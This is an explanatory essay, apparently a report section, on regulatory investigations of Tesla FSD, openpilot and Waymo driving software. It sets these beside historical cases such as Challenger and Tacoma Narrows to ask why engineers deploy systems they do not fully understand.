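The warning software is a kind of runtime guard with the driver as its fallback. It depends on the same cameras as the policy, so the evidence points first to the sensors and the guard. Drivers could in principle have braked, but NHTSA wrote in a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that they may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for stepping in. The policy may also be at fault, since a careful driver dazzled by the sun slows down, and the public files don't show whether FSD had learned to do the same.

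Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened, and began work on better warning software the next day, 28 June 2024. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. NHTSA's wording doesn't support AP's (2026) stronger claim that those three would not have occurred. Tesla has also said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare. If so, the cameras were already capturing enough information and the software wasn't using it. In March NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released this technique or which cars had it.

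Some of the crashes may not have involved an end-to-end policy. The investigation covers every version of FSD, including Tesla's older modular software, and NHTSA has asked which version each car was running. It has also asked for a list of the conditions FSD cannot recognise, all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", and a definition of "regressions", a term in Tesla's internal performance records. Engineers normally use the word for something that got worse after an update, so Tesla's answer could show how often new versions handled poor visibility worse than old ones.

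The public may never see these answers. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

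The case is now in engineering analysis, the stage at which NHTSA tests a suspected defect before it closes the case or seeks a recall. NHTSA (2026) wrote in its opening notice that it would assess whether FSD can detect poor visibility and alert the driver in time. A recall could cover 3.2 million cars, according to AP.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covering about 2.9 million Teslas. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to the insurance publication Carrier Management (2025). In six of the reports, a Tesla drove through a red light and collided with other vehicles in the intersection. Others describe cars that entered opposing lanes or tried to turn onto a road past wrong-way signs. By December NHTSA had 80 reports, 62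 of them complaints from Tesla drivers, according to EVMagz. Complaints can reveal a problem, but NHTSA can't use them to calculate how often FSD runs a red light.

These cases point more strongly to the learned policy than the visibility crashes do. A driver's failure to brake helps explain why a violation ended in a crash, but not why the car entered the intersection. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about its layout or signals triggered the errors. FSD may have missed the light, used the signal for another lane, or recognised the red light and gone anyway. Tesla's engineers may know which of these happened, because they can prompt the network to show which traffic lights it detects, but the answer isn't in the public files.

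According to *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' software under investigation for traffic safety violations*, NHTSA said Tesla had taken action to fix the problem at the Joppa intersection. If Tesla retrained the policy on similar intersections, the correction may also help elsewhere, but if it changed the map or added an exception for Joppa, the same error could still occur at other intersections with the same features.

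In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for evidence on how well FSD detects signals, signs and lane markings. NHTSA (2026) later gave the company until 23 February to answer one question. The investigation was still open in March, when AP listed it among several that Tesla faced.

### Two cars that stopped on a freeway

In October 2025 two drivers died after their Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) summarises reporting by the news site Electrek, which matched the crashes to Tesla's filings with NHTSA. In Florida, a truck clipped a stationary Model 3 on I-4 and pushed it into a second truck. In Arizona, a pickup hit the back of another Model 3 just after 3 a.m. Tesla confirmed in its filings that a driver-assistance system was engaged in both cars, but it blacked out the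 software version and the account of what happened as confidential business information.

Without the version, outsiders can't tell whether FSD or Tesla's simpler Autopilot was in use, or why the cars stopped. The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which would be a fault in perception or in the policy. Or the driver may have stopped responding, and a safety feature may have halted the car. In that case the feature worked as designed but had no safe fallback. Tesla presumably has data that would separate these explanations. It may have legitimate trade secrets in its software, but explaining why a car stopped would reveal few of them.

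In another fatal crash, the evidence points to the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, confirmed that the driver had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

### openpilot and its modified versions

In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of comma.ai, which makes devices that owners fit to ordinary cars to run openpilot. The investigation covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the car's own lane. According to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four of the five injured 11 others. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", which may not mean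 all five. After an early review of the data, it suspects that openpilot didn't adequately detect or respond to the vehicles ahead.

If that is right, the fault lies in the learned policy or its perception, and openpilot's guard could not have helped, because it doesn't use the camera. The supervising driver is also part of the explanation. NHTSA quotes comma.ai's promise of "hands free driving for the car you already have", but in its small print the company tells drivers to stay alert and ready to take over. Drivers who believe the advertisement may watch the road less closely than the system requires.

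Anyone can modify openpilot, so investigators also have to establish whose software was controlling the car. In one of the two fatal crashes, in February 2026, a Toyota with a comma device hit a stopped emergency-service vehicle in Louisiana. Comma.ai reported that the device appeared to be running third-party software. This would help the company's defence, but it doesn't settle the cause, because a modified version might change the driving network, or it might change only the alerts and leave comma.ai's own network in control. Investigators would need the exact version from the device to determine which. If they have it, outside engineers could use openpilot's published code to check some of the findings, which isn't possible with FSD.

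### Waymo's school buses

Waymo has recalled its software because its cars drove past school buses with their stop arms out, a failure much like the one in the invented school-bus example. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, explains how this happened.

Waymo's cars had long had a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, its software sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo identified the first known case on 22 September, found the cause in October, and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over getting out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic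 citations and no collisions.

The fault was probably in the driving software, since the cars had seen the buses and begun to stop. A change to prediction altered what the cars did at school buses, so the worry about side effects is realistic. Waymo doesn't say in its report whether the change involved retraining a network, and ordinary code can have side effects too. But Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour to a particular change and described the mistaken decision in words, which supports Waymo's case for keeping readable parts inside a system that it trains end to end.

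Violations continued after the fix. The Austin school district in Texas complained of five in the two weeks after Waymo announced the update, although some cars may not have received it yet. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test in early December and recorded two or three more violations afterwards. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes one on 19 December, in which a car slowed but apparently didn't stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. The district's total rose from 19 in early December to 24 by mid-January, despite the winter holidays.

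The immediate error in the best-documented of these later cases was different: a remote human assistant gave the car a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026 a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. But the car had needed help identifying a bus with flashing red lights in clear daylight, and Waymo had designed it so that one wrong answer was enough for it to proceed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

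In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The update therefore didn't end the violations, but it could still have made them rarer, because the period since it was finished is much longer than the eight weeks between the first known case and its completion. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents isn't public. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which suggests that later changes helped, although not every violation leads to a citation.

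Human drivers also illegally pass stopped school buses. Cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and only one of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January was a Waymo. Judging which kind of driver does better would also require knowing how often each meets a stopped bus.

### Waymo's overall safety record

Waymo's main defence is that its cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do. It told The Independent that they have "12x fewer" crashes that injure pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%. The figure depends on which human drivers Waymo chose for the comparison and how it allowed for their unreported crashes, but Waymo's statement includes neither the number of crashes nor the human rate. An independent reviewer could check the crashes against the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, but would have to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

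The claim may well be right. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 200 million miles is enough to detect even a 20% reduction in injuries, though not in deaths. But a fleet can injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do and still have a dangerous fault in how it responds to school buses. Waymo considered how often people illegally pass school buses and still decided on a recall.

In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. NHTSA (2026) wrote that the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the NTSB found that the car was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked before the impact. No sensor on the car can see through an SUV, so much of the question is whether 17 miles per hour was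 too fast for that street at that time. A car travelling at 10 miles per hour needs about a third of the braking distance it needs at 17. Both agencies opened investigations. In its preliminary account, the NTSB doesn't say whether a careful human driver would have been going more slowly.

Two further recalls in 2026 show how Waymo can restrict its cars before it corrects their behaviour. One recall covered cars that could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA (2026) recorded that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy. The other covered cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones at speed, and NHTSA noted that Waymo restricted freeway driving in the meantime. These restrictions reduce the risk without changing the driving policy, but only for hazards Waymo already knows about.

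### Approval before sale, or investigation afterwards

NHTSA didn't approve any of these systems before they went on the road. US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the agency investigates suspected defects later. In its school-bus recall report, Waymo classified the software problem as a safety defect and left blank the spaces for naming a federal standard that the vehicle failed to meet.

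This arrangement lets a company correct faults quickly. Waymo had updated its whole fleet more than three weeks before it filed the recall. But a company can release a faulty version just as quickly, and an investigation may take years. NHTSA took 17 months to move the Tesla visibility case to its second stage, and drivers kept using FSD during that time.

In Europe, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle or system before the manufacturer can sell it. The Dutch authority, RDW, gave FSD provisional approval in April 2026 after 18 months of trials on test tracks and public roads. Popa writes that RDW approved it under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems. TimesLIVE's *Tesla seeks EU nod for self-driving tech* (2026) explains that Tesla also used a provision of EU law for new technology that existing rules don't properly cover. Neither route would be enough for a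 driverless taxi. UN regulators have drafted a separate regulation for automated driving systems, and it relies heavily on a safety case.

EU-wide approval of FSD needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa*, citing emails that Reuters obtained, reports mixed reactions from officials who reviewed the Dutch decision. A Swedish official was surprised that FSD could exceed the speed limit, and a Finnish official asked whether Tesla was really proposing hands-free driving at 80 km/h on icy roads. But a Danish official was impressed by how FSD coped with rush hour in Copenhagen.

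The question about speed led to a change in FSD, which could originally exceed the limit by up to 50%, or drive at 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved Tesla's request to cut this margin to 10% in November. A regulator can state a speed cap as a number and a simple program can enforce it, but no similar number describes how the policy will behave on ice. To assess that, the other countries have to judge the Dutch tests.

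RDW doesn't plan to publish the details, and Tesla has tried to keep them confidential, so the public can't judge them. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objects in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting in private could open European cities to hands-off driving based on one national decision. RDW says that FSD can improve road safety if drivers use it correctly.

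Nearly a dozen other countries have since given national approval, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026). Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) still described a vote on 15 December as only possible.

Approval before sale might not have prevented Waymo's school-bus failure. The feature that caused it had been in the cars for some time before a later release made it dangerous, so an authority would have had to test that release in a situation where the software registered the car as blocking a bus. If every update needed approval, Waymo's fix might also have taken longer than two weeks to reach the cars. But an authority with the power to refuse approval could have told Waymo to keep its cars away from school buses until the fix was shown to work. Waymo declined when the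 Austin school district asked it to stop driving at school times.

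## Why do engineers ship systems they do not fully understand?

Waymo kept its cars driving at school times before anyone had shown that its fix worked. Some decisions like this may be careless, but for at least three centuries careful engineers have also used machines that nobody could fully explain. Most of their reasons apply to companies that take safety seriously.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

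Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder at close to atmospheric pressure and then condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and the surrounding air pushed the piston down. According to Thermopedia, the first full-sized engine probably came from a long struggle with models, and it started work near Dudley Castle in 1712. Sadi Carnot didn't publish the first general theory of heat engines until 1824.

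In the meantime, engineers took measurements. In 1765 John Smeaton designed a small engine for experiments. He calculated the load on its piston and the power it delivered, and worked out improvements to the seals and valves. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) reports that the engine Smeaton built for a Cornish mine in 1775 produced 72 horsepower, compared with a total of 60 from the two engines it replaced, and burned about 60% as much coal. Smeaton had roughly halved the coal used per horsepower without a theory of heat.

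The low pressure also made these engines relatively safe, even though people understood them poorly. When engineers moved to high pressure in the early nineteenth century, they still knew little about how boilers corrode or how pressure builds up inside them, and boilers often exploded.

Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, treats this way of working as ordinary engineering. An aeronautical engineer who became a historian, he argues that scientists aim at knowledge, while engineers aim to design, manufacture and operate things that work. One of his case studies concerns aircraft propellers. Between 1916 and 1926, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested 125 propellers in a small wind tunnel at Stanford University, systematically varying the blade shape, airspeed and speed of rotation (Painter, 2023, *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*).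 Engineers had no theory for choosing the best propeller for a given aircraft, but they could choose it using the catalogue of test results, which they relied on for many years.

Theory can also mislead. In the 1940s a new theory predicted that a triangular wing would have less drag at supersonic speeds if its thickest part were further forward. Vincenti's team tested two such wings at about one and a half times the speed of sound, and the one with its thickest part further forward had more drag. The theory had left out friction. The team coated the wings with liquid to see where it dried fastest, which showed that the forward position had made the airflow turbulent over most of the wing and so increased friction. A designer who trusted the theory over the test would have built the worse wing. But the team also spent about a month getting the liquid method to work, because knowing why a wing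 did badly lets a designer judge wings that nobody has tested.

Developers of driving policies rely on tests too, and they can limit where a car drives, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving. Safety margins are harder to apply to a driving policy. An engineer who is unsure how much weight a bridge will carry can make it three times as strong as she expects to need, but a driving policy has no single strength to multiply. A longer following distance helps when the car ahead brakes suddenly, but not when the network misses a pedestrian. The propeller catalogue also worked because a few numbers describe a propeller and performance changes gradually between one tested shape and the next. Engineers can't assume that a network's response to a new scene will lie between its responses to similar ones.

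### Nobody knows the whole system

Few engineers could understand everything in a modern product even if they had the time. People often support this point with a remark by Gerald Jay Sussman, one of the creators of the programming language Scheme. The remark comes from a blog post, *Why MIT now uses python instead of scheme* (2009), whose author heard Sussman speak at a conference and, with his permission, wrote down his words from memory the next day. According to the post, programmers once built large programs from small pieces they understood. Later the components became so large that no programmer could even be aware of all the pieces, and programming became a matter of "doing science on the parts". The post's example involves reading manuals to learn how different operating systems behave, although in some retellings programmers feed inputs into unfamiliar code to see what comes out.

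No one person fully understands a modern software system, but this is a weaker defence of end-to-end policies than it seems. A chip designer and the programmer of a phone's interface may never speak, yet each understands their own part, and engineers can usually find the person who wrote a faulty library. Nobody wrote the internal workings of a trained network, so engineers have no equivalent person to ask when it fails.

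Engineers can understand every part of a system and still miss what the parts do together. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. Complex interactions are ones nobody planned, and tight coupling means that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. He argued that a system with both properties will eventually have accidents in which several small failures combine, even if each part has a backup. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

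In Waymo's school-bus fault, a change to one function made an older one dangerous, which is a mild case of unplanned interaction. End-to-end training removes the written interfaces between such functions, but the functions can still interact inside the network, where their interactions are harder for engineers to see.

Engineers can't use Perrow's two categories, complexity and coupling, to predict how often accidents will happen, and they can change how complex and how tightly coupled a system is. Air traffic controllers reduced both through better organisation and technology. A driverless car that slows down and leaves longer gaps is less tightly coupled, because its guard or a remote assistant has more time to act.

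### What end-to-end learning saves

Developers have economic as well as technical reasons to use end-to-end learning. A modular system needs people to label objects in huge numbers of images and programmers to write the code that connects the modules. Koopman told Yoshida that end-to-end learning lets a company cut both kinds of staff and move faster. He said it takes "a lot less work to get the first 90% working", which makes it seductive to companies and dangerous for safety. He gave no figures. The savings are smaller for a structured system, which often needs labels for its readable outputs, and end-to-end learning also requires developers to collect and sort far more driving data.

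Engineers who work with these systems are open about the tradeoff. Mauricio Muñoz, a research engineer at AI Sweden, told Yoshida that a developer can turn the difficulty of coordinating subsystems into a data problem, but that finding what went wrong then becomes "just short of impossible". At a 2025 industry event in Vienna, Peter Schaefer of the chip maker Infineon predicted that end-to-end AI would lead to driverless cars, but warned that nobody could trust its output blindly. Mathias Pillin, chief technology officer of Bosch's mobility business, argued for keeping separate perception, fusion and planning blocks in a system trained end to end, and said that Bosch's version was already reaching the road. When an audience member asked how interpretable the connections between those blocks were, he had no clear answer. A handful of interviews and conference remarks, some from companies with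 products to sell, can't show what most engineers think, but these people knew about the gap in understanding and thought the benefits justified it, at least for now.

Competition affects which companies accept the drawbacks of end-to-end learning. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, has already taken the slower route. Axios points out that newer rivals can get on the road faster if better AI offers a shortcut. Koopman calls end-to-end learning "another bite at the apple" for robotaxi companies whose modular systems have struggled. Late starters therefore have as much commercial reason to believe in the method as Waymo has to doubt it.

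Managers also see the benefits of a new policy long before they can measure its rarest failures. Suppose a company has 100 supervised cars, each driving 100 miles a day. A new policy reduces driver takeovers from one every 100 miles to one every 1,000, but doubles the rate of fatal crashes from one to two per 100 million miles. On the first day, takeovers fall from about 100 to about 10. After 1,000 days, the fleet has driven ten million miles, and the chance of no fatal crash is e^(−0.2), or 82%, compared with 90% under the old policy. So for nearly three years, the company will most likely see fewer takeovers and no fatal crashes, even though the new policy is more dangerous.

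In this example, investors, customers and managers reward an improvement they can see, and an engineer who wants to delay the release has no data to show them. None of this requires anyone to hide anything. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Yoshida that end-to-end learning "makes for great demos". She still supports careful pilot operations because she thinks AI matures through use.

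### How a warning sign becomes normal

Once a system is in use, engineers can learn about some of its rare failures from near misses. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on shuttle flights for years before the accident, and the night before the launch the contractor's engineers had objected that the weather would be too cold for the seals.

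The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident reported that managers under schedule pressure had broken NASA's rules. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) explains that she set out to study the accident as a case of organisational misconduct, but changed her mind after checking three of the most controversial decisions against NASA's procedures and finding that all three complied. For example, a manager had repeatedly "waived" a restriction on launching with the O-ring problem. The commission took this to mean that he had ignored the restriction, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording an extra review. She concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

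Vaughan's explanation starts with small decisions. After a flight with O-ring damage, engineers treated the damage as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical standard, and when the next flight came back safely, the standard became a precedent. She calls this process the "normalization of deviance". The same engineers who did the analyses later opposed the Challenger launch.

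The way NASA organised its work hid the pattern. At the lowest level of review, engineers could argue for a day over thick packages of charts, but reviewers at the top level had only two pages and ten minutes. Money also affected which problems got attention. One manager told her that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings, because NASA lost an expensive booster whenever the parachutes failed, while a damaged O-ring cost it little.

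The burden of proof also mattered. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers who warned about the cold did not have enough data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe. Data on rare failures are nearly always lacking, which favours the launch if doubters have to prove danger.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA's reliance on earlier flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan rejects the comparison because the engineers' analysis had convinced them that it was safe to fly. She has better evidence than Feynman about what they believed, because she worked through NASA's records and 160 interview transcripts.

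Sincere engineers can still reason badly. NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three for the space shuttle's O-rings because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Likewise, a new bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. NASA also predicted the erosion with a formula fitted to past data, and some measurements were twice the predicted value. Feynman objected to "believing the answer" that such a formula gave.

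A driving company could drift in a similar way. When a supervising driver brakes in time, the company can count the trip as a near miss or as a success. After thousands of takeovers at the same type of junction, engineers may come to see them as routine. Waymo avoided this in one respect when it recalled its software over how its cars behaved around school buses, without waiting for a collision.

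Organizations can also loosen their definition of failure. To certify the shuttle's main engines for a given running time, NASA originally required two samples to run twice that long without failure. When turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which left no margin. Some then argued that a crack wasn't a failure unless the blade broke. Feynman accepted that this might be true, but later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds.

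### An engine designed all at once

He blamed part of the trouble on how NASA had developed the engine. Engineers usually test the materials first, then build and test components such as bearings, and only then assemble an engine. By then they have found most of the serious faults cheaply and know how each part fails. NASA instead designed the shuttle's main engine and put it together "all at once". When blades cracked, the cause could have been the metal, the oxygen around it, heat or vibration, and finding out by running complete engines was slow and expensive. Even a simple fix, such as a new shape for the turbine housing, might have required redesigning the whole engine.

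A pure end-to-end policy presents the same difficulty. Developers train it as a whole, find its faults by testing the complete policy, and can't easily change one behaviour by itself. The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because testing a complete engine can destroy it, whereas a developer can crash a simulated car thousands of times at little cost and then retrain the policy.

The comparison is too generous in another respect, because the shuttle engine still had separate parts whose purpose everyone knew. Engineers could test blades on a special rig, and the cracking seemed to stop after they changed the blades' shape, treated the surface and added insulation. Researchers are only beginning to find comparable parts inside driving networks.

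The engine's record partly supports both sides. It had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half, so repairs made it more reliable. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per flight, so his guess implied a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine per flight, whereas NASA's management claimed 1 in 100,000.

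He admired the shuttle's flight software much more. Programmers checked each new line, then each module, then the complete program, and a separate team looked for faults as a suspicious customer would. But replacing and rechecking the software took so much work that NASA had kept the same computers for about fifteen years, by which time their memory was obsolete and suppliers were hard to find. A self-driving car company that updated its software this slowly would leave known faults in its cars for years.

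### The cost of waiting

Developers can also answer critics by arguing that delay causes deaths, because people keep driving while a safer system waits for approval. At the 2025 US death rate, human drivers cause about 1,100 deaths in 100 billion miles. A policy that was 20% safer would cause 880. If it would have driven that far in a year, delaying it by a year would result in 220 more deaths.

Regulators can't get proof of safety before cars are deployed, because that proof would take billions of miles of driving, which a company can accumulate only by putting cars on the road. The National Academies' committee also writes that some dangers may not be apparent until a system operates in the real world.

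This argument depends on the policy being safer than human drivers. If it is 20% more dangerous, releasing it causes 220 deaths instead of preventing them, and nobody may know before release whether it is safer or more dangerous. The argument is therefore strongest for a small fleet. If a policy were twice as dangerous as human drivers, a company would almost certainly notice from the injuries over 20 million miles, in which the policy would be expected to cause about 15 extra injuries and 0.2 extra deaths. If three million cars received the same policy overnight and each used it for 30 miles a day, it would cause about one extra death a day until somebody noticed. Developers can release a policy gradually without understanding it, as long as they are willing to stop if it turns out to be more dangerous.

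The harm from delaying a system also depends on how much of its use is delayed. Keeping Waymo's cars off Austin's roads at school times would have delayed only a small part of any benefit. But if Waymo is right that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians, the human drivers who took over those trips would have increased other dangers on the same streets.

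## Does working without understanding lead to later surprises?

A gradual release is good at catching failures that appear early. Critics worry more about failures that appear late, after years of good results have led people to rely on a system. Tests cover only conditions that have already occurred or that somebody has thought of. Critics argue that without a theory of why a system passes its tests, nobody can say how far outside those conditions it will keep working. They expect some failures to appear only in service, because success encourages wider use and the world changes, until the system meets conditions that nobody tested.

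That conclusion holds for almost any technology, including those engineers understand well. To make a case against learned policies in particular, critics have to show that systems nobody understands produce more surprises, or surprises that are harder to handle.

### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, calls the gap between knowing that something works and knowing why "intellectual debt". People incur this debt when they accept answers "without independently trying to ascertain the theories that might animate them", as the Berkman Klein Center's *Intellectual Debt* quoted him in July 2019.

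The debt can be worth taking on. Zittrain's example is aspirin, which dates from 1897 and helped patients for more than seventy years before anyone could explain how it worked. He dates the explanation to 1995, but the pharmacologist John Vane had found the main step by 1971, when he showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation.

Zittrain has three worries about taking on the same debt through machine learning. One is that a system can fail on unusual inputs when nobody has a theory of how it works. Students at MIT painted a 3D-printed turtle so that Google's image classifier classified it as a rifle from every angle. A driving policy can also fail this way without an attack, as SimLingo did when there was snow on a stop sign.

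He also worries about systems that interact. In 2011 two sellers on Amazon were offering the same used biology book for about $2 million. Each day, one seller's program set its price at 127.059% of the other's, and the other's program set its price at 99.83% of the first's. Together they raised both prices by about 27% a day, enough to take a $100 book past $1.7 million in six weeks. Either rule was easy to understand, but the result was a surprise because nobody had considered the two together. Driving policies from different companies will share streets, and their rules are much harder to understand.

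Zittrain's third worry is that theory will be neglected. Companies hold most of the data and may be satisfied with answers that work, while researchers who want to explain those answers can't get the data. Driving already shows signs of this. The studies that found policies that relied on traffic cones, or whose driving didn't depend on their written reasoning, used research and open models because outsiders can't examine the policies Tesla and Waymo have on the road. Zittrain proposes a public record of where society depends on unexplained answers, with copies of secret data sets and algorithms held in escrow.

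*Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era*, lecture notes from the machine-learning research group ML@CL, partly disagrees with him. The notes argue that people who understand what a single model is for can deal with its faults by monitoring and retraining it, and that the larger debt comes from splitting a big system among many teams, so that nobody is responsible for understanding the whole. A pure end-to-end policy is a single model, which should make it the easier case. But monitoring detects a failure only after it has happened, which is tolerable for a model that recommends films but not for one that drives a car, where the first failure may kill someone.

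### Has technology always come before theory?

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said when accepting an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported. He meant that the field increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but that nobody understood. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) describes making the same comparison when teaching the history of cryptography. Before there was a theory of secrecy, people trusted a cipher mainly because nobody had broken it yet. Developers have to judge a driving policy in much the same way.

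Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called Rahimi's charge insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He listed inventions that came before the theory behind them, including the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane and the computer. He argued that theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it matters in practice. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. He said researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge.

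In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded that alchemical methods speed up research and fix immediate problems. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems about small building blocks, not mathematics for its own sake, because researchers were talking only about "entire models working as a whole".

LeCun is right that invention can come before theory. A column in Quanta Magazine (2021) even defends alchemy as a useful and perhaps necessary forerunner of chemistry. But LeCun's examples don't show that people were safe while they waited for the theory. Steam boilers, for instance, exploded for decades. Gilbert, a critic quoted in VentureBeat, objects that earlier engineering of this kind was built on natural science. This is partly true of the steam engine. Newcomen had no theory of heat, but experiments in the previous century had shown that the atmosphere presses hard enough to drive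 a piston.

Nguyen of Google DeepMind writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that reliable technology typically emerges from theoretical understanding. This is compatible with LeCun's seemingly opposite view if inventions tend to come before theory and reliable versions of them come after it.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a stronger historical claim in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). People outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers don't understand how their own AI systems work. Amodei says they are right to be, because this ignorance is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He has an interest in the subject, since Anthropic researches ways to see inside AI models and hopes to gain a commercial advantage from them.

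Amodei's claim is wrong if taken literally, as aspirin shows. He compares training a model to growing a plant, and farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years by keeping the ones that did well, without knowing about genes. For centuries, horses usually pulled road vehicles, and nobody could inspect their decisions either.

A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. Newcomen couldn't have explained heat, but he could have said what every valve in his engine was for, because he had put it there. Engineers can read every number in a trained network but can't say what most of them are for. That may well be new among manufactured machines. Amodei's examples of things people understand only in principle include economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain, none of which anyone manufactures.

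He was writing about generative AI, such as chatbots, and added that its opacity keeps it out of many safety-critical uses. But Tesla was already selling driving software based on an opaque end-to-end network.

### A bridge, two airliners and two drugs

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. Its engineers had calculated how far a steady wind would push it sideways, and it could withstand the push of a much stronger one. But they had made the deck far narrower and shallower for its length than the decks of earlier large bridges. In the wind that day the deck began to twist, and the twisting changed the airflow in a way that made it twist further, which engineers call flutter.

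The collapse is a good example of success leading people beyond the conditions they had tested, but a poor one of working without a theory, because the designers had an excellent theory of steady loads. That theory made them confident enough to build such a slim deck.

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, carried passengers from 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. Engineers already knew that repeatedly pressurising a cabin could crack the metal, and de Havilland had tested a section of cabin that survived more than 15,000 cycles. But engineers had previously loaded that section to about twice its normal pressure, which slightly stretched the metal at its weakest points and made it more resistant to cracking, so the test result did not hold for the cabins that carried passengers.

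On the Boeing 737 MAX, larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software that could push it down. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly, and two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's engineers understood the sensor, the software and the tail surface it moved. During development they had also let the software move that surface about four times as far. The NTSB later found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator without reproducing the false reading or the several alarms it would set off. Zittrain classes the case as technical debt, where quick fixes pile up until a system becomes hard to manage.

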